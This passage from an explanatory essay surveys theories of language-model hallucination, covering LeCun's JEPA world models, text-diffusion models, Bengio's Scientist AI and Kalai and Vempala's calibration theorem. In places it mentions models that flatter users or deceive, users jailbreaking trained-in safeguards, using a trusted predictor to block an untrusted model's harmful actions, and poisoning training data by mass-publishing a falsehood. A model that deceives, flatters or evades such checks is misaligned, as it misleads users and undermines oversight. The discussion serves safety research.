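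In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama 2 models, which had learned from ordinary text. A simple probe could recover a place's approximate latitude and longitude from the internal activity that its name produced. Other probes recovered approximate dates for historical figures and works of art. These models contain a rough map and timeline, although nobody trained them to produce either. LeCun could reply that the map is not a world model in his sense, because it is a set of static facts and does not predict what an action will change.

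Routes through a city come closer to what he means, because each turn changes where the driver is. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks' directions were almost always valid. Two routes that end at the same junction must allow the same onward turns, but the networks often allowed an onward route after one journey and ruled it out after the other. When the researchers reconstructed the street plan that the predictions implied, it contained streets that do not and could not exist. Closing 1% of the streets cut the share of valid directions from nearly 100% to 67%.

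A related 2025 study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied the same idea to physics. Vafa and co-workers trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted their next positions accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the forces acting on the planets. The forces it output did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the law that best fitted them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had apparently learned to predict orbits without learning the single law that produces them.

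Together, the experiments refute the claim that networks trained to predict the next token have no world model. They support the weaker claim that such a network may contain a partial model, which works on familiar inputs but fails on slightly unfamiliar ones, and that nothing in the output shows when it has failed. Confidently giving directions down a street that does not exist is very like hallucinating. It is less clear whether the architecture causes these failures, because in at least one case changing the training data alone helped. Vafa, Chen and colleagues found that networks of the same design recovered a more accurate map when trained on random routes than on sensible ones, probably because random routes cover more of the possible turns.

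### What a model of physical scenes could correct

If LeCun's programme succeeded, a system would learn from video how objects move, support one another and fall. It ought then to answer the question about the ruler correctly, along with many others that no document covers. Learning from video might also help with a few popular misconceptions, such as the belief that the Earth is flat, which conflicts with how ships and shadows look. It would not help with the belief that humans use only ten per cent of their brains, because ordinary video contains no evidence about that.

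A model of the physical world would do almost nothing to help with the birthday example, because even a thorough understanding of that world leaves all 365 dates about equally likely. One could widen the term "world model" to include a catalogue of people's birth dates, but then the system would need the same document that the language model was missing.

A world model could catch only some of the errors in the engineer's biography. A model of how lives unfold could reject a page on which she builds a bridge before she is born. It could not detect a wrong birthplace if the page also placed her school and patron in that city, because the account would be consistent. Most hallucinations are like the wrong birthplace, possible but false, so a consistency check would miss them.

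A measure of how far to trust a prediction would help with the birthday example. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that future AI systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are, as people can, and that when a prediction is uncertain, a system should act, observe the result and correct its model. He gave the example of infants who throw their toys from a high chair and watch them fall. For a birthday, the equivalent would be to look for the record or say "I don't know". But a system could recognise unreliable predictions without having a model of how objects behave, and vice versa.

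### Predicting a representation instead of words or pixels

LeCun's proposed replacement starts from a difficulty with video. A language model's vocabulary is finite, but there are so many possible next frames in a video that nobody knows how to compute a useful distribution over them. Networks that LeCun and others trained to predict the frame itself produced blurred pictures because they averaged the possible outcomes. In his example, a camera pans slowly across a lecture hall and stops halfway. A good predictor could infer that the room continues and probably has more seats, but not what the people in those seats look like.

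His answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. During training, the system receives a visible part x, such as the beginning of a video, and a part y that it has to predict. One network, an encoder, turns x into a list of numbers, s_x, called its representation. Another encoder turns y into s_y. A predictor then takes s_x and a further variable z, and computes an estimate of s_y. The variable z stands for whatever x leaves open, such as which way another driver will turn. The error is the distance D between the estimate and s_y, for the best choice of z:

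F(x, y) = min over z of D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

Training adjusts both encoders and the predictor to make this distance small. The encoder of y does not have to preserve everything, so it can drop the faces in the lecture hall and keep the shape of the room. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without needing the position and speed of each molecule.

If both encoders always output the same numbers, whatever the input, the distance is zero for every pair even though the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse, and a good part of his recent research concerns how to prevent it. Contrastive methods create mismatched pairs and train the system to give them large distances. Dawid and LeCun consider these methods unpromising, because the number of mismatched pairs needed can grow exponentially with the complexity of the data. They prefer to add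 terms to the training objective that force the representations to carry information. One such method, VICReg, keeps each number in the representation varying from one example to the next, and penalises correlations between the numbers so that they don't all carry the same information. Another term in the objective limits how much information z can hold, since otherwise the system could put the whole of y into z.

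### Scoring whole answers and searching for the best

The function F is an example of an energy function. An energy function takes a pair of inputs and returns one number, which is low when the two fit together and high when they don't. Dawid and LeCun give the example of snow on the road, which should have low energy with slow driving and high energy with fast driving. To answer a question x, the system looks for the y with the lowest energy:

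y* = the y that minimises F(x, y)

An autoregressive model fixes the opening of an answer before generating the rest. An energy function can score complete answers, so a bad ending worsens the score of an answer that starts well. A system that uses an energy function can also vary the amount of computation, searching for as long as a question requires.

Planning adds the world model to this search. In his ETH talk, LeCun described it in roughly the following steps:

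1. A perception network turns what the system observes, along with anything relevant in its memory, into a representation of the current state of the world.
2. The system proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state that would result.
4. An objective function scores that state, with zero meaning that the task is complete. Further functions, called guardrails, add a penalty for harmful states along the way.
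5. The system changes the proposed actions to reduce the total, and repeats the prediction until it finds no better plan.

Asked to get the coin onto the floor without touching it, such a system could consider pushing the table, predict that the ruler would stay balanced, and then consider lifting the apple. It would need only one pass through the world model to answer the original question about the ruler. Language would come last, as what LeCun calls an interface to a system that thinks.

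LeCun argues that this design would also be safer than a language model. Developers can only discourage bad outputs from a language model through further training, and users keep finding ways round that training. In his design the guardrails apply to every output, so he says nobody could "jailbreak" it. After the talk, an audience member asked how an engineer would express "don't bump into the wall" when the system works with abstract representations. LeCun replied that each constraint would need its own small network, trained on a few examples, to recognise a violation. The search would avoid whatever that network flagged, so the guardrail would be only as reliable as the network's training. A guardrail against stating falsehoods would need a network that could recognise falsehoods, which is the problem the guardrail was supposed to solve.

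### Why the lowest energy is not a probability

Dawid and LeCun say openly what the design gives up. Energies are uncalibrated: they come in arbitrary units, so one cannot compare the energies of two separately trained models, and it is hard to tell from an energy how uncertain the system is. To convert energies into probabilities, one has to choose a scale β and divide by a total over all possible answers:

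P(y | x) = exp(−β F(x, y)) / Σ exp(−β F(x, y′))

where the sum runs over every possible answer y′. For long texts and video, this sum is far too large to compute. For a birthday it has 365 terms, which makes it possible to see what the scale does. Suppose one date has energy 1 and the other 364 have energy 3. The search returns the first date without hesitation. With β = 1, the probability of that date is only about 2%. With β = 5, it is about 98%. The same energies, and the same answer, are compatible with near-ignorance and near-certainty.

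The search also always returns an answer. Even if all 365 dates have the same energy, the system will name one unless its designers have given it another option. They could add "I don't know" as a candidate, but deciding how low its energy should be compared with a date's again requires a calibrated scale. An energy-based system can have such a scale, and in a case this small its designers could fit β to data, but the architecture doesn't supply one. LeCun advises researchers to abandon probabilistic models, whereas Bengio wants a system whose main output is a probability. For hallucination, this difference matters more than whether a system generates text one token at a time.

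### Checking claims against a store of facts

One architectural remedy does target false statements directly. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, agree with LeCun that the fault lies in the design, but they keep the language model and add a checker. While the model writes, a program extracts each factual claim as a subject, relation and object. It then checks the claim against a knowledge graph, which is a database of facts in the same form, and against rules, such as that a river's source lies higher than its mouth. The claim appears in the answer if it passes, and otherwise the system abstains.

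Ackermann and Emanuilov compared this design with other approaches to answering factual questions. Retrieving relevant documents and giving them to the model raised accuracy from 50.1% to 89.5%. The version with the checker scored 89.1%, so the checker did not improve accuracy further. Its advantage was in abstention: its reported rate of false answers was zero, and every abstention was justified. When they instead trained a model to abstain, only 56.7% of its abstentions were justified.

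The perfect scores follow largely from the set-up. If the graph is correct and the program extracts every claim correctly, a false claim cannot get through, and Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that their evaluation assumes perfect extraction. They describe architectural changes of this kind as "necessary and sufficient" in domains with structured knowledge. The experiments support sufficiency at most, and only for questions the graph covers. An obscure person's birthday is probably not in the graph, and the system would then correctly decline to answer. The result is still relevant to LeCun's argument, because the checker looks facts up and contains no model of how the world changes.

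### What the new designs have shown

The best-known results for LeCun's approach come from V-JEPA, a family of models from his years at Meta. They learn from video by predicting the representation of hidden parts. In the ETH talk, he described a test borrowed from developmental psychology, in which infants watch a toy car appear to float after it is pushed off a platform. Six-month-olds take little notice, but ten-month-olds stare. To test V-JEPA in a similar way, researchers slide a 16-frame window along a video and measure the prediction error at each step. The error rose sharply when a thrown ball vanished in mid-air. LeCun called this the first case he had seen of a purely self-supervised system, trained without human labels, acquiring some common sense.

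He also reported that a small network trained on top of a later version, V-JEPA 2.1, estimated depth from a single image better than one built on DINOv2, a widely used image model. A planner using a world model reached target arrangements of objects in a simulated environment in fewer than 25 steps. A newer training method, which prevents collapse by pushing the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution, works on simple simulated tasks and runs on a single graphics processor, but his group has not yet scaled it up. These are his own summaries from a talk in which he skipped the tables of results.

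The rise in a model's prediction error when a ball vanishes could become the basis of a hallucination detector for physical claims. But prediction error can only expose falsehoods that are improbable given what came before. It would miss a false birthday of 15 June, which is no less probable than the true date.

AMI Labs has published little to judge. Brown University reported that the company had raised more than $1 billion. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) listed industrial process control, power plants and pharmaceutical manufacturing among the uses LeCun has in mind. According to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* ("billions chase 'spatial intelligence'"), which relays a TechCrunch report, co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building, and he gave no product plans or dates.

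Other groups use "world model" to mean different things. The start-up World Labs introduced a model that generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as staying consistent with what it has seen while "imagining what lies beyond it", a useful feature for a film-maker. LeCun maintains that systems for generating video are not world models. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released PAN 2, which predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA does, and then turns the prediction back into video. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) lists the qualities PAN 2's developers tested, including physical consistency, causal coherence and whether objects persist.

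All of these tests concern images, video, depth or control. They give promising evidence that JEPAs learn useful things about physical scenes. But they do not count false statements in text, such as errors in biographies or birthdays, so they cannot show whether the designs hallucinate less than language models. They were not meant to, since LeCun's company is aiming at factories and robots.

### Text-diffusion models as a test

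A better test of the architectural diagnosis would change how a model produces text but keep its training data the same. Text-diffusion models come close to this. In training, developers hide a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model learns to restore them. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of blanks. At each step it computes probabilities for all the blanks at once and fills in those with the highest-probability predictions, until none remain, so the end of a sentence may be filled in before the beginning.

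If left-to-right generation were the main cause of hallucination, text-diffusion models should hallucinate much less than autoregressive models trained on the same text. If the cause is missing information, both should do about equally badly on the birthday. The comparison is complicated because a text-diffusion model doesn't necessarily revise its work. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie et al., 2025) describes a model called LLaDA, which by default keeps each token it fills in. An early mistake in the engineer's birthplace would then stay in the text, and the model would fill in the remaining blanks around it.

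LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, and its developers trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. They compared it with Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size, which was trained on about 15 trillion. Both scored roughly 65% to 66% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The training data differed in amount and content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the order in which the models write. LLaDA's similar score from less text might count in favour of diffusion, or it might reflect a better choice of text.

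By contrast, in a comparison Google DeepMind published in May 2025, its experimental Gemini Diffusion scored well below the autoregressive Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on two of three tests. It scored 40.4% against 56.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 69.1% against 79.0% on a multilingual test of general knowledge. It scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with 30.9% against 28.5%. Google did not disclose the size or training data of either model, so Gemini Diffusion's lower scores may have nothing to do with diffusion.

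Neither comparison measures hallucination directly. A multiple-choice test measures whether a model prefers the right answer among the listed options, and it gives no credit for abstaining. A more informative experiment would train both kinds of model at the same size on the same text, give them the same post-training, and ask open questions that allow "I don't know". The outcome for long biographies is hard to predict, because a model that could replace earlier tokens might recover from the wrong city. The outcome for birthdays is easier to predict. If the training text never gives the date, a network that learns to fill blanks will fill them with dates that are common in such sentences, whether it writes the month or the day first.

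## The argument that models imitate human assertions instead of reporting beliefs

Text-diffusion and autoregressive models write in different orders, but developers train both to reproduce text that people wrote. Bengio's diagnosis concerns this shared target.

Bengio is mainly concerned that capable systems will deceive people or pursue goals that nobody gave them, the theme of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he developed his alternative, Scientist AI, for that reason. He comes closest to discussing hallucination in his interview with 80,000 Hours, where he complained that today's leading models often have "excessive confidence in their answers" and said he would prefer a system that admits when it does not know. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) singles out "confident falsehoods" as a failure to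 prevent, so it takes only a short inference to apply the diagnosis to hallucination. The diagnosis applies less directly to facts that a model invents than to falsehoods it repeats, because Bengio's own examples are false things that many people already say.

### Bengio's premises

Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Most training text records that somebody asserted something, which is different from recording that it is true.
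2. A model that learns to predict this text learns how probable an assertion is in a given context. That depends on who is writing, and for whom, as well as on the facts.
3. A question put to the model therefore brings out what a person would say in reply.
4. Post-training rewards the answers that people approve of, which adds a pressure to please.
5. Neither stage rewards the model for stating an accurate probability that a claim is true.

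The argument implies that the model will state falsehoods wherever people's assertions are unreliable, and that its training does little to make it mark those falsehoods as doubtful.

Bengio accepts exceptions to the first premise. He treats computer-checked proofs, program outputs and scientific measurements as facts in a stronger sense than a sentence in a blog post, and his remedy depends on them. On the third premise, he told 80,000 Hours that a prompt can change the persona that answers, but the user still gets what that persona would say. For example, a model told to answer as a doctor gives the kind of answer doctors write.

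The fourth premise rests on how companies make chatbots. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, to developers training assistants to please. In LawZero's 2026 press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, Bengio describes most current AI as trained "to act like us, to imitate, to please". The link between pleasing and falsehood is clearest when the person rating an answer cannot check it. For example, a rater who doesn't know a stranger's birthday can see only that one answer gives a date and another does not.

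The last premise doesn't fully hold when post-training automatically checks a program or a proof, because the model is then rewarded for being right, whatever people would have said. But the reward still depends on the final answer, so a model that guessed correctly gets the same reward as one that knew, and neither has to say how sure it was.

The premises are compatible with a language model having information about what is true. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer at 80,000 Hours, suggested that current models probably represent the truth internally, because it helps them predict text, and then distort it in what they write. Bengio completely agreed, but objected that users have no reliable way to ask for it, because the model answers any question by imitating what some person might say. How accurate the internal estimates are is an empirical question.

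### Ten pages about one claim

A simple example shows how much imitation can differ from belief. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone looks at the evidence. An author writing on the subject asserts the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. The training text contains ten pages on the subject, of which nine assert the claim and one does not mention it. A model that imitates these pages will assert the claim about nine times in ten, whether or not it is true and regardless of where the nine authors found it.

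The posterior depends very much on where they found it. Bayes' rule starts from the prior odds, here one to one, and multiplies them by a factor for each independent piece of evidence. The factor is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If all ten authors worked independently, the odds become

1 × (0.8 / 0.3)⁹ × (0.2 / 0.7) ≈ 1,950

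to one in favour, a posterior of about 0.9995. If the nine pages all copied one source, they count as a single assertion. If the silent page also tells us nothing, perhaps because its author never considered the question, the odds are only 0.8 to 0.3 and the posterior is about 0.73.

| Where the ten pages came from | How often an imitator asserts the claim | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent authors | about 90% | 0.9995 |
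| Nine copies of one source, and a silent page that tells us nothing | about 90% | 0.73 |
| Nine copies of one source, and an independent author who left the claim out | about 90% | 0.43 |
| Authors who would assert the claim just as often if it were false | about 90% | 0.50 |

If nine of ten pages support a claim but are copies of one source, and the tenth is by an independent author who left the claim out, the posterior falls below the 0.5 it started from. If the tenth page is instead uninformative, about 27 in 100 such claims would be false. If all ten authors wrote independently and nine made the claim, about one in 2,000 such claims would be false. The imitator would state the claims in these last two cases with the same assurance.

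Better text prediction narrows this gap but does not close it. Suppose a model has to predict whether an eleventh, independent author will assert the claim. If the first ten worked independently, the right probability is 0.9995 × 0.8 + 0.0005 × 0.3, or about 0.80. If nine copied one source and the tenth adds no evidence, it is 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3, or about 0.664. To predict these probabilities correctly, the model has to account for the copying and for how likely the claim is to be true. But neither probability is the posterior. Even a claim that is certainly true gets only 0.8, since some authors leave it out, and one that is certainly false gets 0.3. Anyone who knew those two rates could recover the posterior from 0.664 by computing (0.664 − 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.3), which is about 0.73, but a user cannot recover it from one generated sentence.

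### How Scientist AI would treat the same pages

Bengio and colleagues would begin with a stage they call contextualisation, in which a program rewrites every source as a true statement. Most sources become records of communication acts, with the author, place of publication and date attached. In one of their examples, the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions states that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The record that the society stated this in 2025 is true, and the system can accept it without accepting the claim about the Earth. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true statement once the record names the person who said it. Statements about the world itself use a second form of words, which they call factual syntax. Among the records, only direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements may use it.

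The next step gives the truth of each claim a place in the system. A latent variable, or hidden variable, is something that the data don't show directly but that helps to explain them. Whenever a record states that somebody asserted X, the system must include "X is true" among the hidden variables that might explain the record. For a page from the example above, the probability of the record is

P(asserts X) = P(asserts X | X true) × P(X true) + P(asserts X | X false) × P(X false)

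which for the first page comes to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. To predict the records better, the system has to improve its estimate of P(X true) as well as its estimates of how authors behave. It therefore learns something about X even though no record states whether X is true. An ordinary language model may do something similar inside its network. The difference is that here the variable has a name in plain English, so a user can ask about it.

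A neural network called the Predictor, or Q, then learns to answer such questions. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns Q(y | x), a number between 0 and 1. The target is the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the set of n records and P₀ is the prior, which favours explanations with shorter descriptions. The training objective has to be zero when Q matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues state this as a requirement and do not commit themselves to a formula. They also forbid any reward for what happens as a result of an answer, so users' approval plays no part in training. Bengio compared the result to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people do something foolish with it.

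The Predictor could still imitate people if asked. For each possible next word, a user can ask it how likely it is that a given document continues with that word, and the answers together give the usual next-token probabilities. Bengio and colleagues use this to argue that rewriting the data loses nothing a language model would have learned.

Hard questions need more than a single pass through a network, so the design adds a second trained component, the Explainer, which proposes hidden statements relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates how probable these statements are, and the system averages over several sets of them. For the ten pages, the Explainer might propose that eight of the nine agreeing pages copied the ninth. If the Predictor gave this a probability of 0.6 after comparing the pages' wording and dates, the system would output 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.9995, or about 0.84.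 The Explainer's output resembles a chain of thought, but each step is a statement with its own probability, and the objective penalises inconsistent probabilities.

Finally, ordinary program code, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, releases either the number or a symbol meaning "no prediction". In the formal design, the Scaffold withholds the number when the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of some specified harm too far, as with a question about building a bomb. The symbol therefore doesn't mean "I don't know", since the number itself reflects ignorance. Bengio and colleagues also define a classifier that labels a number "True" if it is near 1, "False" if it is near 0 and "Unknown" if it is in between, and they recommend abstaining in safety-critical uses when uncertainty is large.

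None of these parts writes a biography, so a developer who wanted one would need another program to propose sentences, and the Predictor would score each claim before it reached the reader. Bengio and colleagues describe this arrangement as a way to block harmful actions by an untrusted model. Using it against false statements would extend their idea. It would resemble Ackermann and Emanuilov's knowledge-graph checker, except that it would estimate the probability of each claim instead of looking it up.

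### The case for accuracy

Bengio and colleagues divide their case that the Predictor would be accurate into four components. The first is that treating statements as communication acts makes the learning problem well defined. The claims that the Earth is round and that it is flat can't both be true, but it can be true that one page contains the first claim and another contains the second. Bayes' rule can therefore be applied to consistent data.

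Bengio and colleagues argue next that hidden factual variables favour explanation over imitation. A single fact about a chemical compound can account for what textbooks, patents and laboratory reports state about it in several languages. A system that tracked only who asserts what would need a separate account of each statement. Because the prior favours short descriptions, it should favour the explanation based on the fact. They present this as an assumption with supporting arguments, and they want experimenters to test it.

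Their third component is that the Predictor's probabilities approach the posterior as computation grows. The prior and the data together determine the posterior exactly, so training has a correct answer to aim at even though the data can't prove or refute most interesting claims. For example, "The posterior for this claim lies between 0.70 and 0.75" is either true or false, and a system can in principle learn to judge it correctly.

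The remaining component is the one closest to hallucination, that confident errors become vanishingly rare. Bengio and colleagues choose a tolerance ρ and count a failure in two situations:

- Q is above 1 − ρ/2 although the posterior is below 1 − ρ.
- Q is below ρ/2 although the posterior is above ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it assigns a claim a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. They prove that the share of such failures, among the questions that users ask, shrinks towards zero as training continues. This follows almost directly from their assumption that gaps of more than ρ/2 between Q and the posterior become rare, since every failure involves such a gap. The result therefore adds little to the assumption that training works. It also compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with the truth.

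In his 2025 talk, Bengio said that people can trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, but that when it replies that it doesn't know, it might still have been able to work out the answer. *A Safety Case for the Scientist AI*, a set of slides (Bengio, 2025), adds the condition that the system must be sufficiently capable and well calibrated. Such a system would sometimes be less helpful than it could be, which is a smaller fault than inventing an answer.

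### Whether "X is true" keeps its meaning

The verified statements in the training data would mostly be about theorems, programs and measurements, and nearly all the records outside mathematics and the sciences would be communication acts. Users would still ask about history, medicine or other people, and factual syntax might not mean the same thing in those subjects. Bengio and colleagues reply that "X is true" appears as a hidden variable whenever anyone asserts X, so the system is trained on factual syntax in every subject its data covers. They also expect the meaning of a new sentence to follow from the meanings of its words, as it largely does for existing language models.

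Wiblin raised a version of this worry with Bengio in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying he could imagine the method either extending well to psychology or "completely falling apart". Bengio answered that it would fail by lacking confidence. The system would give a probability far from 0 and 1, which is what he wants when a system doesn't know the answer.

That answer deals with a lack of information, but the meaning of the variable could also be wrong. Suppose that "X is true" came to stand for "reputable sources agree on X". In mathematics and programming the two almost always coincide, so the verified records would hardly distinguish them. In medicine or history, reputable sources have sometimes agreed on a falsehood, and the system would then give the falsehood a high probability. This error would look exactly like knowledge. At Bengio's 2025 talk, an audience member asked which part of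 the programme would be hardest, and he named this kind of drift in meaning. He thought it shouldn't happen but could not completely rule it out.

Bengio and colleagues argue from compression that a variable with a deviant meaning would have to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and the reports of many authors, and that every misfit would make the overall explanation longer. This argument is persuasive against eccentric meanings but weaker against "reputable sources agree", which fits most of the same evidence and differs from the truth only in unusual cases. They suggest testing for the problem by asking about the same claim in both wordings, rephrasing and translating it, and checking whether the answers stay consistent. A system that had learned to report the consensus could pass many of those checks, so the informative cases would be those where measurements have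 overturned a consensus.

### Errors in the approximation and in the posterior itself

Exact Bayesian inference is infeasible with many variables. Ten true-or-false variables have 1,024 possible combinations, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The Explainer reduces the work by concentrating on a few relevant statements. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computation, so they propose safety margins to allow for error. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.02 and a decision requires a posterior below 0.10, the Scaffold should wait until the Predictor's estimate is below 0.08.

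Such a margin is only as good as the estimate of the error, and they leave measuring that error to future work. Their result on confident failures also weights questions by how often each comes up, so after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions. Those are the questions LeCun expects language models to answer with nonsense, so this design would reduce the problem he described but might not eliminate it.

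The posterior can also be wrong. By "honest", Bengio and colleagues mean that the answers are calibrated and serve no purpose beyond answering, and they say an honest answer may be mistaken because of a bad prior, too little data or a set of hypotheses that leaves out the right one. In the example of the ten pages, a prior that treats the authors as independent gives the claim a probability of 0.9995 when nine of them copied one source, and more computation only brings the Predictor closer to that wrong number. The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm. It doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes, which include most hallucinations.

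*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that no number of associations can show whether one thing causes another, the reverse is true, or something else causes both, without causal assumptions or action in the world. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI could learn from records of what happened when people or machines acted, without having acted itself. The objection has limited relevance to false statements if the prior is even, because a system that could not separate two causal explanations would divide its probability between them and give a cautious answer. If the prior strongly favoured one of them because it was simpler, the answer could be confident and wrong.

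### Who sorts the sources

Much of the design depends on contextualisation, for which Bengio and colleagues give a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that engineers would choose the wording for a whole database at a time, without judging individual statements, and that a small percentage of errors would make little difference. That is plausible for scattered errors, but an error that affected a whole database would be more serious, because the system would treat everything in it as established.

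The boundary between factual syntax and communication acts is hard to draw even in simple cases. The definition reserves factual syntax for direct measurements, executed computations and proofs. Yet the paper gives the Earth orbiting the Sun as an example of a verified fact, though astronomers inferred it from many measurements and most documents only assert it. Bengio and colleagues also want to treat published scientific theories as communication acts, so that the system need not accept the current consensus. Under a strict reading, the Earth's orbit would be one of these theories. A definition loose enough to count it as a fact would also include many textbook claims, some of them wrong.

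Copying presents a similar problem. A record holds a claim's source and date but generally not where the author found it, so the system has to infer that. An attacker could exploit this by publishing the same falsehood on a thousand websites under different names, and would succeed if the system mistook the copies for the work of independent authors. Bengio and colleagues point out that each page would be evidence only that somebody made the claim, and that other explanations would compete with the claim being true. They add that this does not rule out attacks that distort the data as a whole or the sorting program.

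### The popular misconception and the obscure birthday

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that current language models would start saying the Earth is flat if they saw it repeated often enough. Wiblin objected that they mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed that this is true when a model isn't playing the part of a believer, but said models reproduce prejudices that most people share. A model can reject a misconception by imitating well-informed writers, so his diagnosis predicts falsehoods mainly where those writers share the error, or where the wording of a question leads the model to imitate someone who believes it.

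The belief that humans use only ten per cent of their brains lies between these cases, since some people repeat it in good faith and others correct it. Suppose, for illustration, that the training data contains nine pages repeating the belief, all copied from one source, and one measurement, such as a set of brain scans, that is fifty times more probable if the belief is false. The copied pages raise the odds that the belief is true to 2.67 to one, and the measurement divides them by fifty, which gives a posterior probability of about 0.05. Another thousand copies would not change this number, but would make an imitator repeat the belief more often. Bengio's remedy is most promising in this case. However, the system must still identify the copies and treat the report of the scans as reliable, and that report may itself reach the system as something that somebody wrote.

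For the birthday, there may be no evidence to weigh. Writers who don't know a person's date of birth usually leave it out, so almost every sentence in the training text that begins "she was born on" goes on to give a date. A model that imitates such sentences supplies one. The Predictor, with no record of the person, should give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.003. If a developer had used it to check DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday, it should have given each about that probability, and none would have passed. An energy-based search for the best answer lacks this kind of calibrated scale.

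Bengio's remark that a system short of data gives probabilities far from 0 and 1 holds for a yes-or-no question with an even prior, but not for a date, where each candidate should get a probability close to 0. A classifier that printed "False" for anything below 0.01 would reject all 365 dates, although one of them is right. To arrive at "I don't know", the Scaffold would need a separate rule that compares the dates and detects that none is much more probable than the others. That rule is easy to program, but somebody has to write it.

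Now suppose that a single document does state the birthday, and that documents of this kind give the right date 95% of the time and otherwise a wrong one at random. This document raises the posterior probability of the stated date from 0.003 to 0.95. The posterior takes account of every record, but a trained network has limited capacity and may not retain a fact it saw once. The Predictor might then give the right date a probability near 0.003, a cautious failure, or it might confuse the person with somebody else and be confidently wrong. The theory predicts that confident failures become rare with enough computation, but it does not specify how much is enough for facts of this kind.

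### Experiments

Bengio and colleagues do not report training a Predictor or measuring how often one would state falsehoods. They list tests of their assumptions as future work, and LawZero also describes the experiments as proposals. One paper on LawZero's website reports experiments on whether ordinary language models can detect changes that researchers make to their internal activity, but it does not test the new training method.

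Bengio described two plans in the 80,000 Hours interview, dated 16 April 2026 in the forum post *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*. One is to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare each with an ordinary model of the same size and training data. The other is to take a larger pretrained model and continue its training with the new objective and the rewritten data. This would be much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply. He hopes the extra training will steadily improve scores on tests of deception without reducing general ability.

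A model that does not deceive can still estimate a date poorly, so tests of deception would not settle the question about hallucination. A direct test would ask both models factual questions of varying obscurity and compare their stated probabilities with how often they were right. Bengio has already had trouble measuring general ability. He told 80,000 Hours that when his group fine-tuned openly available models on almost anything, their benchmark scores fell, probably because the developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A lower score after Scientist AI training would therefore not show that the new objective had made the model less capable.

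## Why a model calibrated to its training text must still make false statements

Bengio's remedy is a system with calibrated probabilities. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a pretrained model with calibrated probabilities will state some kinds of falsehood at a predictable rate, even if its training data contains no errors. The two positions are compatible because they use "calibration" differently. Bengio wants calibration about claims, while the theorem concerns calibration to the text, measured over pieces of information instead of single tokens. The proof was published at a conference in 2024, and Kalai and Vempala later worked on the PGGB paper, which extends it.

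A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days. Suppose she must instead say either "it will rain" or "it will stay dry". If she picks mornings at random and announces rain on 30% of them, her announcements will match how often it rains, but she will be wrong on about 42% of days.

When asked for the birthday of somebody its training data never mentions, a calibrated language model may give every date the same low probability, 1 in 365, as LawZero's Predictor should. The Predictor would report that probability, but the language model picks a date at random according to those probabilities and writes it as a plain statement, which will be false 364 times in 365.

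### Facts that follow no rule

Kalai and Vempala's proof covers what they call arbitrary facts, whose truth no rule determines. Their example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is useful when it suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna", but a program that writes whole sentences using the same probabilities will report meals that never happened. Systematic facts, such as 572 being smaller than 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

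"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" proves that, for arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate is at least about the share of facts in the training data that occur exactly once. The exact bound is this share minus the model's miscalibration and two further terms, one that shrinks as the data grows and one that is tiny when falsehoods far outnumber facts. If half of all posts about people's lunches report something that no other post reports, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

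The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that no unseen claim is more likely to be true than any other. Kalai and Vempala expect errors in the data and misleading prompts to raise the real rate. They concede that some features of real text, such as documents containing several facts, might lower it.

### Generating a statement and judging one

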